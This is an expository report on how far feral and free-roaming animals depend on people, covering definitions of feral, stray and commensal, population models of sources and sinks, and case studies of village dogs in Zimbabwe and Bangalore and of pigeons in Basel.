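# Commensal Free-Roaming Animals and Independent Feral Populations

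## What feral, commensal and self-sustaining mean

Feral animals live free but descend mainly from domesticated ancestors. Dogs, cats, pigs, goats, horses, cattle, camels, chickens and pigeons have all formed feral populations, some in cities and some on unfarmed land. People use "feral" or "stray" both for a village dog that eats scraps behind the houses and for a goat on an uninhabited island. The goat already lives without people, but if the villagers left, the village's dogs would lose most of their food and probably die out.

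How far feral animals depend on people is mostly a question about food, predators and births, but it is partly a question about words. Ecologists, archaeologists and rabies-control officials have used "feral", "stray" and "commensal" in different senses, some of which settle the question by definition. For example, if "feral" means "living without human help", then no feral animal depends on people, whatever it eats.

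### Feral and free-roaming

*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how domesticated animals and plants go wild, defines a feral organism or population as one that lives free and descends primarily from domesticated ancestors. Unlike those ancestors, it reproduces without deliberate human help.

Feral animals can live close to people. Gering and colleagues point out that animals often go feral in farmed fields and cities, without returning to anything like wilderness. An animal can also receive limited, deliberate help and still be feral. The review counts feral cats and horses that people sometimes feed, because they remain highly self-reliant compared with their domestic relatives and no longer do the job people bred them for. The distinction therefore depends on breeding rather than food. Putting out a dish for the cats behind a restaurant does not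 turn them into livestock, but penning them, choosing the sires and raising the kittens at least starts to.

The word "primarily" matters too, since few of these populations have unmixed ancestry. Polynesian voyagers carried red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, into the Pacific, and centuries later the birds' descendants bred with chickens that Europeans had brought. People have also domesticated some feral animals again, including the ancestors of longhorn cattle. Biologists long considered Przewalski's horse a wild species, until ancient DNA showed that it descends from horses of the Botai culture. Ancestry shows that an animal is feral but very little about whether it depends on people.

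A free-roaming animal is one that nobody confines, whether or not it has an owner. A family dog that wanders the street all day and comes home to eat is free-roaming but not feral.

Some writers treat these ideas as stages of one process. *Going Wild in the City* (Göttert and Perry, 2023), a review of feral animals in urban settings, repeats a three-stage scheme by Bonacic and others in which careful owners keep a domestic animal, poor husbandry lets it roam, and roaming leads to a fully feral population with no human inputs. Under this scheme, a city pigeon that lives on dropped bread never reaches the last stage. Yet the review also describes feral populations, such as Canada geese, that grow very large because human activity subsidises them, and it stresses that the transition between domestic, feral and wild is gradual. These two uses of "feral" are inconsistent. Gering and colleagues'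 definition is better because it leaves dependence on humans as a question for evidence, whereas the three-stage scheme excludes it by definition.

### Four kinds of dog

Researchers have classified dogs by behaviour, origin, whether they live in town or country, access to public property and dependence on humans. Boitani, Francisci and colleagues (2016) write in *The ecology and behavior of feral dogs* that this variety makes it hard to compare studies.

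Their own chapter describes a scheme that Boitani and Fabbri proposed in 1983, with four categories:

- **Owned restricted** dogs depend fully on people, who supply all their needs on purpose and also confine them.
- **Owned unrestricted** dogs have an owner on whom they depend, but they roam for at least part of the time.
- **Stray** dogs live near people and find food and shelter there. This is a mixed group. Some still have a social bond with humans, perhaps because someone abandoned them, and others show various degrees of fear or tolerance.
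- **Feral** dogs stand at the far end of the scale from the owned ones.

The scale measures a dog's social bond with people, which is worth measuring but does not show whether a population could survive without them. A pack that lives around a rubbish tip and bolts whenever a person comes near is about as far from pets in temperament as dogs can get, yet it would starve if the council closed the tip. A friendly dog that greets every passer-by, on the other hand, might feed itself by catching rabbits.

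Perry (1993), in *Dog ecology in eastern and southern Africa*, describes a second scheme, from the World Health Organization (WHO). (This is B. D. Perry, a rabies researcher in Nairobi, not the co-author of the urban review.) The scheme is a grid of three levels of dependency by three levels of restriction, and it distinguishes four kinds of dog: restricted, family, neighbourhood and feral. Feral dogs have no restriction and no dependency. The grid doesn't measure need directly, because it defines "no dependency" as receiving none of one's essential needs *intentionally* from humans. A dog that eats nothing but refuse therefore falls in the same category as a dingo, the long-established free-living dog of the Australian bush.

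Perry's grid records whether somebody looks after a dog, which suits its purpose of identifying the dogs a vaccination team could reach. Owners can bring restricted and family dogs for injection, neighbourhood dogs might take an oral vaccine where they gather, and Perry would remove true feral dogs if possible. The variable is misleading only if a reader takes "no dependency" to mean that the dog could survive without people.

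The term "stray" has conflicting definitions. Boitani and Fabbri use it for an ecological category. According to Perry, the WHO considers the term misleading and wants to reserve it for any dog that breaks local regulations. A stray in the WHO's sense may be a feral dog, a lost pet or a family dog out for a walk without a collar.

### Sharing the table, and paying for it

"Commensal" comes from the Latin for sharing a table. In a strictly commensal relationship, one species gains and the other neither gains nor loses, which ecologists write as +/0. The relationship is parasitic (+/−) if the second species loses and mutualistic (+/+) if both gain.

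A single dog eating one household's scraps fits +/0 well enough, but a whole village's dogs fit it less well, mainly because of rabies. Perry calls the domestic dog by far the most important species in maintaining and spreading the disease in Africa. Wandeler, Budde and colleagues (1988) note in *Dog Ecology and Dog Rabies Control* that dog populations depend on food, water and shelter, which people either provide or deliberately withhold, and that dogs often become numerous enough to serve as a main host of rabies. The scraps that benefit dogs therefore also increase the harm to people, because more food supports more dogs, rabid dogs meet susceptible ones more often, and above some density the infection can sustain itself. To stop it, the WHO proposed in 1984 that 70% of dogs be vaccinated, which people have to pay for.

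City pigeons also fit the term "commensal" imperfectly, though the harm they do is milder. Their droppings foul ledges, statues and station roofs, and building owners pay for cleaning and netting.

In *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues try to rescue the term "commensal" by weighing the harms and benefits that animals bring to people, but they more or less give up. Disease is an indirect harm and crop loss a direct one, so it is hard to put them on one scale. Feral cats carry toxoplasmosis, which also affects people, but they eat rodents that carry many other diseases, so it is unclear whether the cat is a parasite, a commensal or a partner. They advise treating such relationships as "fluctuating and complex" and defining the animals instead by their dependence on people, which they call being "anthrodependent".

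Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues, in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, keep the word and narrow the ledger. Only effects on fitness count, meaning survival and reproduction, and the animal's gain must be much larger than any net effect on the human side. On this rule the pigeons pass easily, since a cleaning bill does not stop anybody from having children. Dogs are harder to place. A death from rabies is a fitness cost if anything is, so the answer would seem to turn on how common the disease is. A village with vaccinated dogs could have commensals while the next village, with the same scraps and the same sort of dogs, has something closer to parasites. That is an odd result for a label which is supposed to describe how an animal lives. (Primatologists have the same trouble with monkeys around towns and farms, and Maréchal and McKinney (2020),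 in *The (mis)use of the term ‘commensalism’ in primatology*, trace their commentary on it to a conservation workshop in Oxford, where the clash of vocabularies between disciplines came up as an obstacle to working together.)

The strict sense of "commensal" is still worth keeping, provided it means only that an animal lives off another species' food or shelter without harming or benefiting that species. Whether the animal needs the arrangement is a separate question. In parasitic dependence, the animal needs the host's support and harms the host by taking it. A pig that raids a maize field but could live just as well in the forest does harm without being dependent. Fawthrop and colleagues depart from the older usage by including dependence in their definition of "human-commensal" and requiring that the population differ genetically from its non-commensal ancestors.

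### Fed, using, needing

A subsidy is any food, water, shelter or protection that exists because of people, whether or not anybody means to provide it. Examples include an open bin, a leaking standpipe, a warm roof space and a street that leopards avoid. Animals can relate to subsidies in three quite different ways, and a lot of imprecise talk about feral animals comes from confusing the three.

The WHO grid records whether people feed the animal on purpose. This describes human behaviour and does not show that the animal could not survive without the food, as with the feral horses and cats that Gering and colleagues describe.

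An animal can use human buildings or waste without depending on them. Observers often take such use as proof of dependence, perhaps because the use is easy to see. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite kestrels, which roost in buildings but do not depend on them. Fawthrop and colleagues cite American black bears, which scavenge from urban rubbish only when the opportunity arises.

An animal may also depend on people who do not intend to provide for it. Black rats can survive in northern Europe only because they can live in houses, though people don't want them there. Living at a distance from people does not show whether an animal depends on them. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite tracking data on farmland brown rats that travelled 3 to 6 kilometres in a night to feed at refuse sites. A survey that looked only at where those rats slept would have missed that they fed on human refuse.

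Animals can also depend on people for some needs and not others. Barn swallows in many places nest on human structures but probably take no human food, whereas brown rats rely on people for both shelter and food. A village dog that lives largely on household waste may also benefit from the absence of large predators near the houses. A population could therefore lose one subsidy without much trouble but collapse if it lost another, so it makes little sense to ask whether an animal "depends on people" without saying for what.

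### One animal and the whole population

Everything so far could be about a single dog. Persistence is about populations, and the two can come apart in either direction.

A population can survive without people even if most of its members cannot. Suppose that a hundred dogs live around a village, and that the surrounding country could feed only twenty without it. When the people go, eighty dogs die or leave. Most of the dogs depended on people, but if the remaining twenty can raise enough pups to replace themselves, the population depended on people only for its size. Now suppose instead that every adult dog learns to hunt and lives out its natural lifespan, but nearly all the pups die in their first months. No adult needed the villagers to stay alive, but the population dies out within about a dog's lifetime.

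Fawthrop and colleagues assess dependence at the level of the population for a related reason. Use of human resources varies within a population by sex, age and season, so no individual is typical. It also varies between populations of the same species. Tree sparrows live close to people in East Asia but mostly do not in western Europe. Rats depend on buildings in some places but have spread through Pacific islands far from any. It is therefore much better to ask whether a particular group of dogs depends on people than whether dogs in general do.

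A self-sustaining population keeps up its numbers through its own births, without newcomers, which are animals that join it from homes or farms by escape, release or abandonment. Its yearly growth rate λ, counting only its own births and deaths, must average at least 1. An independent population would remain self-sustaining without any human subsidy. A flock of pigeons that raises plenty of young on dropped bread is self-sustaining but may well not be independent. A group of dogs whose numbers hold steady only because people keep abandoning more dogs is neither.

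Some biologists would set a higher bar for independence than this. Fawthrop and colleagues count a population as dependent if removing human resources would either drive it extinct or significantly reduce its numbers or range. The hundred dogs that fell to twenty and stayed there would be dependent by their test, but independent if only extinction counted. Both usages are valid, so a claim that a feral population "depends on humans" may mean that it would vanish without them or only that it would shrink. Fawthrop and colleagues list as an open question why some populations would vanish and others would only shrink.

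The island goat passes the test even though people brought its ancestors there, because a subsidy counts only if it still supports the population. Subsidies that outlast the people who made them are harder to classify. A hillside that farmers cleared will go on feeding goats after the farmers leave, for as long as the trees don't grow back. Fawthrop and colleagues cite an estimate that humans have modified 95% of the Earth's land, directly or indirectly, and ask how to tell a human resource from a natural one under those conditions.

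## How to tell whether a population depends on people

A feral dog population can hold steady for decades either because its own young replace the dogs that die or because owners keep abandoning enough dogs to make up the losses. Yearly head counts would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing births, deaths and arrivals.

### A population that only looks stable

Four things change the size of a population: births, deaths, arrivals and departures. *Source-Sink Dynamics* (2020), a teaching chapter for ecology students, adds and subtracts all four to get from one year's number to the next. A shorter version is enough for most questions about feral animals:

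next year's number = λN + I

Here N is this year's number, λ is the growth rate from the population's own births and deaths, and I is the number of newcomers each year. The equation has no separate term for animals that move away, so they in effect count as deaths. Both worked examples below use invented numbers.

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that 20 newcomers arrive each year. Without the newcomers, the population would shrink by a fifth every year. With them, it settles at the size N where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. Solving N = λN + I, where I is the number of newcomers per year, gives N = I/(1 − λ) = 20/0.2 = 100. At that size, deaths exceed births by 20 each year, but the newcomers make up the difference, so yearly counts stay at 100.

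If newcomers stop arriving, a population of 100 that shrinks by 20% a year falls to 80 after one year, 64 after two, and 51 after three. About 11 animals remain after ten years, and about one after twenty.

A rising count doesn't show that births are keeping up with deaths either. If the same population starts at 40 and the newcomers keep arriving, it grows to 52, 62 and 69 on its way to 100, although more animals die than are born every year. For the same reason, it matters whether a study's λ includes arrivals and departures. The teaching chapter's λ does, so it equals 1 for any population that holds steady, whereas the λ in this report leaves them out.

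The model assumes that I is fixed, which is not always realistic. *Quantifying the contribution of immigration to population dynamics*, a review of birds and mammals by Millon, Lambin and colleagues, reports that about the same number of Siberian flying squirrels arrived each year however many were already there, whereas fewer red-backed shrikes arrive when the territories are full. Pet abandonment is probably closer to the squirrel pattern, because owners are unlikely to consider how many animals already live where they leave a pet.

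### Sources and sinks

The first example rests on an idea from the ecologist H. Ronald Pulliam's 1988 paper *Sources, sinks, and population regulation*. A source is a place where births exceed deaths, leaving surplus animals. A sink is a place where deaths exceed births, so the population dies out unless animals keep arriving from a source. Hull, Morzillo and Liu (2011), in *Impact of a classic paper by H. Ronald Pulliam*, describe this reliance of sinks on sources as part of Pulliam's central message.

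A sink can hold far more animals than the source that supplies it. In the teaching chapter's exercise, the source has room for only 25 animals but produces a surplus of 10 a year. The sink has a λ of 0.9, so by the formula above it settles at 10/0.1, or 100 animals. Four fifths of the animals in this system therefore live in habitat where the population would die out without immigrants. Pulliam concluded more generally that when the surplus is large and the deficit small, only a small fraction of a population may live where births make up for deaths.

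A population's numbers can hold steady because animals keep arriving from elsewhere, even when it would otherwise shrink. Greenland white-fronted geese winter at more than 70 sites in Britain and Ireland, and over a third of them go to the Wexford Slobs in south-east Ireland. The total fell from 35,700 birds in 1999 to 22,100 in 2012 while Wexford's number held steady, so Wexford had long been thought to supply birds to the smaller sites. Weegman, Bearhop and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Integrated population modelling reveals a perceived source to be a cryptic sink*, using counts, numbers of young and over 21,400 sightings of marked birds. Estimates from the marked birds alone showed a rapid decline at Wexford. The estimates matched the counts only when they included arrivals, which exceeded departures in every year from 1982 to 2010. According to Millon and colleagues, cougars in one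 heavily hunted district had a λ (yearly growth rate without immigration) of 0.84 to 0.89, yet their density stayed level for five years because others moved in from the surrounding country.

For feral animals, the source is often a set of homes and farms, which weakens one objection to the theory. Wild animals are supposed to leave a good place for a bad one because others have taken all the good breeding sites, but it is not obvious that they would do so often. Boughton (2000), in *The Dispersal System of a Butterfly*, calls such movement an evolutionary enigma, since animals that can choose where to live ought to avoid places where they fail to breed. He reports a review of 25 vertebrates and three plants in which only the plant studies gave clear evidence of sources and sinks. Plants are an easier case because wind or animals carry their seeds, which cannot choose where they land. An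 abandoned dog does not choose where it is left either, so the evolutionary objection has little force against the idea that homes sustain a feral population.

The evidence from wild animals is still limited. Furrer and Pasinelli (2016), in *Empirical evidence for source–sink populations*, reviewed 90 assessments from 73 publications and found sinks more often than sources, but few of the studies had measured all four of births, deaths, arrivals and departures.

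### Three cases

The growth rate λ is not a fixed property of a kind of animal. It rises when people put out more food, and it falls when the animals crowd each other. Any population that fills its surroundings and receives no newcomers will have a λ of about 1, however well or badly it would do elsewhere. The useful figure is therefore λ when there is room to spare, with the subsidy and without it. That gives three cases:

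| | λ with subsidy | λ without subsidy | If only newcomers stop | If newcomers and subsidy both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept up by newcomers | below 1 | below 1 | dies out | dies out |
| Kept up by subsidy | above 1 | below 1 | persists | dies out |
| Independent | above 1 | above 1 | persists | persists, perhaps in smaller numbers |

The middle row is easy to overlook because even a careful study of births and deaths would show a healthy population until the food stopped.

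Crowding can also make a healthy population look like one that needs newcomers. Boughton distinguishes a true sink, whose population goes extinct when arrivals stop, from a pseudosink, where arrivals have pushed numbers above what the place can support. Deaths exceed births in both, but in a pseudosink this is only because of crowding. If arrivals stop, its population shrinks to the number the place can support and stays there. Boughton studied Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly that lives in clearings and on rocky outcrops in the mountains of California. While the clearings were full, butterflies spilled over from them onto the outcrops and made the outcrops pseudosinks. Bad weather in 1992 emptied clearings, and the outcrop populations survived without the arrivals. A village where people dump many dogs could be in the same position, with pups dying mainly because there are too many dogs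 for the scraps. Measuring λ under those conditions would put the village in the first row of the table, perhaps wrongly.

In the second worked example, which illustrates the last row, 10,000 feral animals live in a district with bins, barns and spilt grain. Without these, the population would fall to 2,500 and sustain itself at that level through its own births. Like the hundred village dogs that fell to twenty, it is independent, even though people account for three quarters of its numbers. A farmer who wants the animals gone needs to know that closing the bins won't get rid of them. A health officer worried about rabies may care much more that there would be 7,500 fewer animals without the bins, barns and grain.

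It could take years to see which kind of population this is. If the 10,000 animals decline by a fifth each year at first, the counts will be 8,000, 6,400 and 5,120. This is the same curve as in the first example after its newcomers stop, but with a hundred times as many animals. The decline would then slow as each survivor found more food, and it would stop at 2,500. Extending the early curve would wrongly predict about 1,070 animals after ten years and eventually none.

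The size of the remnant also matters. A population of 2,500 can survive a hard winter or an outbreak of distemper that could wipe out a remnant of 20, even if the remnant's growth rate (λ) is above 1 in an average year.

### What animals eat

Most claims that feral animals depend on people start from the animals' diet. Researchers examine droppings or stomach contents, or watch the animals feed. This can show which human foods the animals eat, in which seasons, and sometimes how much, but not whether they need those foods.

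Diet studies based on droppings can also understate how much food animals get from people. Hair, bone and seeds remain recognisable after digestion, but bread and porridge mostly don't, so a dog that lives on porridge and catches one rat may appear to live by hunting rats.

Stable isotopes can help show how much of an animal's food comes from people. These are forms of an element that differ slightly in weight and don't decay, and their proportions in an animal's tissues reflect those in its food. Maize, sugar cane, millet and sorghum contain relatively more carbon-13 than wheat, rice or most trees and shrubs. In wooded country where people live on maize, the carbon in a dog's hair can therefore show roughly how much of its diet came from the village during the weeks the hair was growing. Bone reflects diet over years. The heavier form of nitrogen becomes more common with each step up the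 food chain, which helps to distinguish a diet of meat from one of plants.

The method fails where human and wild foods have similar proportions of carbon isotopes. Many tropical grasses resemble maize in this respect, so a dog that eats grazing antelope on the savanna could look like one fed on maize porridge. Cats that eat mice from a maize field also take in carbon from the maize, and it is unclear whether to count that as human food. Even if we knew that exactly 80% of a population's diet came from people, we would not know whether the animals could replace that food, or whether enough of them could to keep the population going.

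Millon and colleagues also describe using isotopes to work out where an animal was born. This can identify migrants from far away, but it probably helps little with a dog abandoned two streets from its home, because that dog grew up on the same water and much the same scraps as the dogs already there.

### Taking the food away

Researchers can directly test whether a population needs food from people by removing that food, as they have done in experiments on city pigeons. If numbers fall, the food was supporting some of the animals. How far they fall, and whether they then level off, helps show which of the three cases applies.

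When people stop feeding a population, a drop in the count does not always mean that animals have died. Pigeons, for example, may simply move to another square where people still feed them. A population that cannot sustain itself may also appear to survive in a short experiment, because long-lived adults can live for years without raising any young.

A population that levels off after people stop feeding it may still depend on the animals they abandon. Suppose that in the first example food kept λ as high as 0.8, and that without it λ drops to 0.5. With 20 newcomers still arriving each year, the population falls from 100 and settles at 20/(1 − 0.5), or 40. Nearly all of these animals would be gone within about six years if people also stopped abandoning animals, but an observer who saw the population level off might well conclude that it could live without people, like the 2,500 animals in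 the second example.

A population that survives without food from people may still need one of the other subsidies. People can hardly ever remove all the subsidies at once on purpose, but it has happened by accident where a whole community left, as on the Scottish islands of St Kilda.

### Counting births and arrivals

The most direct way to estimate λ is to track known animals and record how many die, how many young survive to breed, and how many breeding adults came from outside. Boitani and colleagues did this with feral dogs in the Abruzzo mountains of Italy. Good records show whether a population replaces itself under present conditions, which distinguishes the first row of the table from the other two. They can't distinguish the second row from the third, because the subsidy continues during the study.

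Newcomers are hard to tell from local animals that researchers missed when the animals were young. The most common method, used by nearly half the studies in Millon and colleagues' review, is to mark all the local young and treat any unmarked breeder as a newcomer. When researchers genetically tested 244 unmarked long-tailed tits, they found that 41 had local parents. Feral dogs and cats hide their litters, so the error could easily be larger for them.

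Losses are also uncertain, because a marked animal that disappears may have died or left. Counting every departure as a death makes the estimate of λ too low. Some street puppies, for example, go missing because a family took them in. Researchers can also cause the deaths they record. Studies of brushtail possums in New Zealand and Australia both suggested that the populations were sinks, which researchers attributed to deaths from the stress of capture and handling.

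Different methods can also give quite different answers for the same population. For a Californian population of the marbled murrelet, a seabird, a comparison of growth rates put yearly arrivals at 16% of the population, while an analysis of parentage put them at 2% to 6%. The birds were raising very few young, so how much of the population's stability the arrivals can explain depends on which figure is right.

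A population can receive many newcomers without needing them. In Millon and colleagues' review, newcomers from other populations typically made up 57% of new breeders in birds and 26% in mammals. It is unlikely that most of the populations studied were sinks, which would die out without newcomers. Millon and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring populations commonly exchange animals in both directions. For feral animals, the source of the newcomers also matters. Dogs arriving from houses can be evidence that a feral population depends on people, but dogs arriving from another feral pack are not, unless that pack lives off people.

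One or two years of records won't settle much, because λ varies with the weather and can drift over time. At Wexford the geese raised fewer young per head after 1995 than before. In the 39-year data set for *Environmental drivers of metapopulation dynamics*, Schindler, Fox and colleagues (2026) trace the wider decline of these geese to low breeding success after earlier springs and heavier snow. A population could likewise move from one row of the table to another even if people didn't change what they feed it.

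### Genetic isolation

If a feral population is clearly genetically distinct from the pets and livestock around it, few of those animals can have joined it and bred over many generations. The population must therefore have sustained itself through its own births, at least on average over that time. This is strong evidence against the first row of the table, and it doesn't require tracking individual animals.

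Genetic isolation doesn't show whether a population depends on people for food. City pigeons could breed only among themselves for a century while living on bread from people. Isolation also takes time to show in the genes, so a population that people founded recently may still resemble local pets even if none has joined it since. In very small populations, chance alone can change the genetic makeup quickly, which makes them look older and more separate than they are.

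A lack of genetic difference proves even less. As a rule of thumb, about one newcomer breeding successfully per generation is enough to stop two populations drifting far apart genetically. A population of 10,000 would do just as well without so few arrivals. Conversely, newcomers that die before breeding pass on no genes, though they may make up a good part of the count at any moment.

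## Food from people: village dogs and city pigeons

Food is probably the easiest subsidy to measure. Researchers have followed village dogs on foot to see what they eat, mapped the bakeries and rubbish piles around street dogs, and tracked city pigeons by satellite. The effects of food shortages are better known in pigeons than in dogs, because much of the pigeons' food in Basel and Barcelona disappeared while people were counting the birds.

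### What village dogs eat

Butler, Brown and du Toit (2018), in *Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore*, describe how dogs fed in Gokwe, a farming area beside a wildlife reserve in north-western Zimbabwe, between January 1995 and June 1996. The 937 people in the 33-square-kilometre study area grew maize, millet, sorghum and cotton, kept cattle and goats, and owned 236 dogs. All the dogs roamed freely, but the team found no sign of feral ones. The results therefore cover only owned dogs, and unowned dogs might feed differently.

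The team collected 945 droppings from 72 dogs and identified the remains under a microscope. Droppings show the range of foods well, but they make small items look more important than they are. Two observers therefore also walked behind 16 adult dogs, for 486 hours in all, a quarter of them at night. They estimated the mass of everything the dogs ate and noted whether a person had given it to them. The two methods gave quite different pictures of the same diet:

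| Food | Share of droppings containing it | Share of the mass that the watched dogs ate |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, bones and skin of mammals | 81% | 49% |
| Sadza (maize porridge, the staple food) | 88% | 22% |
| Human faeces | 56% | 21% |
| Insects | 12% | 3% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 70% | 2% |
| Chicken | 7% | 2% |

By mass, 88% of what the watched dogs ate came from people or their livestock, but people gave them only 13% on purpose, nearly all of it sadza. The dogs found the rest, mostly outside the homesteads. Farmers left more than half of their dead livestock where it lay, and households threw leftovers into open pits at the edge of the yard. Dogs searched their own yard, then went straight to the next. Insects were the only animals the watched dogs killed and ate. The WHO's classification of dogs counts only food that people provide intentionally, so it would miss about seven-eighths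 of this food.

Human faeces were an important part of the dogs' diet because 120 of the 130 households had no latrine. Dogs found the faeces by smell and dug up any that people had buried. The team estimated that these households produced about 120 kilograms a day, or half a kilogram for each dog. The faeces contained more than twice as much protein as sadza and about as much energy. They were also available year-round, like sadza, whereas carcasses turned up irregularly.

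The figure of 88% may be slightly too high. The droppings contained 18 species of wild mammal, but the observers saw dogs eat only five. Some owners hunted springhares (large jumping rodents) with their dogs, and some went into the reserve to set snares. The observers had to ask permission three or four days ahead, and Butler and colleagues suspect that owners avoided hunting while they were being watched. Even so, a dog that eats a springhare while hunting with its owner is not really living apart from people.

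The dogs clearly lived off the village, but it's harder to say how many could have lived without it. If the villagers left, the porridge and faeces would disappear at once, but some carrion would remain. In a strip of the reserve next to the farmland, the team recorded 484 kilograms of carcasses per square kilometre over the 18 months, against 696 on the farmland itself. The dogs would have to share this carrion with vultures and wild carnivores, which already killed some of the dogs. It might support a few dogs, but probably nowhere near 236.

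Butler and colleagues expect that latrines alone would not reduce dog numbers, because the dogs would switch to other waste. Adult dogs were also in good condition in more developed parts of rural Zimbabwe, and in Gokwe most adults of both sexes scored in the top two of five body condition classes. The team suggests that steady food lets females breed all year, which would help explain why the country's village dogs were increasing by about 6.5% a year even though most pups died young. They did not count litters, so the link between food and births in these dogs is still a hypothesis.

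### Refuse or households?

Plans to reduce street dog numbers often assume that the dogs live on garbage, so that cleaner streets would mean fewer dogs. Some researchers believe instead that particular households feed most of the dogs. Bhalla, Kemmers and colleagues (2021) compared the two ideas in northern Bangalore in *‘Stray appetites’*.

Researchers chose 28 squares of the city, each about 250 metres across. In January 2019 they cycled every street in each square, usually four times over two days, and photographed the dogs. They recognised 761 individuals and used the number seen only once to estimate how many they had missed. They then rode the same routes again to map bakeries, butchers, restaurants, small shops and rubbish piles containing fresh organic matter, and used a map to count houses.

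Dog density ranged from 192 to 1,888 per square kilometre. Houses were the most important predictor of density, followed by bakeries and then rubbish piles. A model with only houses and bakeries did almost as well as the best model, which also included rubbish piles, while models without houses did much worse. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that direct feeding supports most of the dogs, while rubbish is a supplement for dogs attached to households and the main food for the others. They also noticed fewer large rubbish piles than people generally suppose, since door-to-door collection seemed to work well in many streets.

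This evidence for direct feeding is weaker than it looks. More houses mean more people, and so more waste and shelter as well as more handouts, and a count of houses cannot separate the effects of the three. The team's map also didn't distinguish homes from shops, although the areas were mainly residential. Dogs may gather near bakeries as much for the bins as for the customers.

The study's estimate that only 10% to 18% of households feed street dogs has a more serious problem. Bhalla and colleagues calculated this share from the number of dogs per house rather than observing it, and assumed that each feeding household supports 1.4 dogs, a figure from villages in South Africa and Bali. The calculation therefore assumes that households support all the dogs, which is the point in dispute. The estimate also fits badly with the team's interviews, in which 15 of 19 people from the poorest group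 and 5 of 26 from the richest said they fed street dogs. The interviewers did not choose people at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole city, but they suggest that many households may each give a little food, rather than a few giving a lot.

In Gokwe, where the Zimbabwe team weighed what dogs ate in a day, handouts were only a small addition to scavenged food, even though the dogs had owners. Nobody took these measurements in Bangalore, so it is unclear whether handouts are most of the diet there or a small part of it. If refuse feeds the dogs, a city can reduce their numbers by collecting it, but if households do, the city has to change the habits of thousands of people. Of the 40 respondents who fed street dogs, 18 also wanted the city to remove the dogs.

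Whether the dogs eat waste or are fed, their food comes from people. Bhalla and colleagues recommend better waste management and less feeding around bakeries, but they did not test whether either would reduce the number of dogs.

### Ledges and crop milk

City pigeons descend from domesticated rock doves, which in the wild nest in caves and crevices on cliffs. Buildings offer similar sites, and pigeons nest on window ledges, balconies, monuments and roof beams. In *Protecting buildings against feral pigeons*, Haag-Wackernagel and Geigenfeind (2008) narrowed the entrance to a pigeon loft above the nave of St Matthew's Church in Basel, where about 120 free-living birds slept and nested, by a centimetre at a time. A few pigeons squeezed through a gap 5 centimetres wide by turning their chests diagonally, but none got through at 4 centimetres. A few could also perch on a ledge 5 centimetres wide.

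The rock dove eats seeds, but its city descendants eat almost anything people drop. *Spatio-temporal Use of the Urban Habitat by Feral Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Rose, 2005) reports that pigeons first used European cities mainly for nesting and flew out to the fields to feed. After the Second World War, food became cheap relative to wages, so people threw more of it away and could afford to buy extra for the birds, and pigeon numbers rose in most European cities. Rose also cites two ornithologists, Johnston and Janiga, who think that changes in farming, also a human source of food, did more to increase the numbers.

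With a steady food supply, pigeons can raise young at almost any time of year, for reasons listed in *On the epidemiology, biology and food-dependent reproduction of the feral pigeon* (Boxler 2016). A pair lays two small eggs, replaces a lost clutch quickly, and may lay again while still feeding the previous brood. Both parents feed the chicks crop milk, a rich secretion from a pouch in the throat, so they don't need to find insects or other special food. Under ideal conditions a pair can raise up to 12 young in a year.

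Raising pigeon chicks takes a lot of food. A chick's weight increases 22-fold in its first three weeks, and an adult feeding a ten-day-old chick eats nearly two and a half times as much as one that isn't breeding. Breeding also takes time, and a bird that spends the whole day looking for food cannot sit on eggs. Haag-Wackernagel and Geigenfeind note that a regular food supply frees time for breeding, which allows some pigeons to breed all year.

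### Where Basel's pigeons feed

To find out where the birds got their food, Rose attached satellite receivers to 80 pigeons from three lofts in Basel. The lofts provided nest boxes but no food or water. Between July 2002 and November 2003 she recorded 575 daily tracks of where the birds went after leaving their lofts.

Most birds stayed within the city. Among pigeons with more than four tracks, nearly half fed only in the streets around their loft. Nearly half also used the Rhine port of St Johann, where grain spilled as workers moved it between ships, trains and silos. Only about 8% went to farmland. The longest trip, to fields, was about 5.3 kilometres. Pigeons from the loft at St Matthew's never went that far, apparently because they had reliable food at the port, about a kilometre away.

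The birds spent on average only 31% of daylight hours outside the loft and did not need more time in winter. This suggests that Basel's pigeons could have searched longer if food had become scarce. Rose had to choose birds strongly attached to their lofts so that she could recover the receivers, and she thinks young birds and non-breeders may travel farther.

In some other cities, many pigeons feed in the surrounding countryside. Rose cites studies in which most birds did so in Brno and Bratislava, and about half did in Milan. A measure that works on pigeons fed in the streets of one city may therefore not work in another.

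### When the port closed

The port at St Johann closed at the end of December 2009, and the pigeons at St Matthew's lost their main source of food within days. According to the port's managers, about 60 tonnes of grain a year had spilled there, and pigeons ate most of it. Boxler calculates that this could have fed around 5,700 birds all year.

She and Haag-Wackernagel had already been recording the colony's nests every two weeks since November 2005, and they continued until October 2013. They had also ringed the birds and caught the whole colony at night from time to time to count it. This gave them four years of records before the closure and four years after it, covering 831 broods:

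| | Before the port closed | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding pairs per year | 48 | 36 |
| Nesting attempts per pair per year | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Eggs per clutch | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Eggs that hatched | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| Hatched chicks that fledged | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Young fledged in the whole colony per year | 60 | 27 |

The average night count of pigeons fell from 111 to 82 (26%), and the number of young leaving the nest fell by more than half.

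The pattern of losses fits how much energy each stage of breeding requires. Eggs take little energy to produce, and a sitting bird eats relatively little, so hungry pairs laid as many eggs per clutch as before and hatched the same proportion. But they waited longer between clutches, about 92 days instead of 67, and lost more chicks during the weeks when chicks need the most food. Some pairs stopped breeding. A smaller clutch wouldn't have helped much, because a single chick has no sibling to keep it warm. In earlier Basel records, one-egg clutches were about ten times less likely to produce a fledged chick.

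Most of the breeding figures improved again in the fourth year after the closure. Boxler suggests that the birds may have found food elsewhere or the survivors done better because there were fewer of them. If reduced crowding was the reason, the colony was settling at a lower number rather than dying out.

The study has no comparison colony that kept its food, so another change in Basel around 2010 could have contributed. But the breeding records make food shortage a convincing explanation, because the losses came mainly at the stage where food matters most. The pigeons could still eat whatever people dropped in the streets, so the closure shows only the effect of losing one large source of food.

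### Killing, persuading and feeding less

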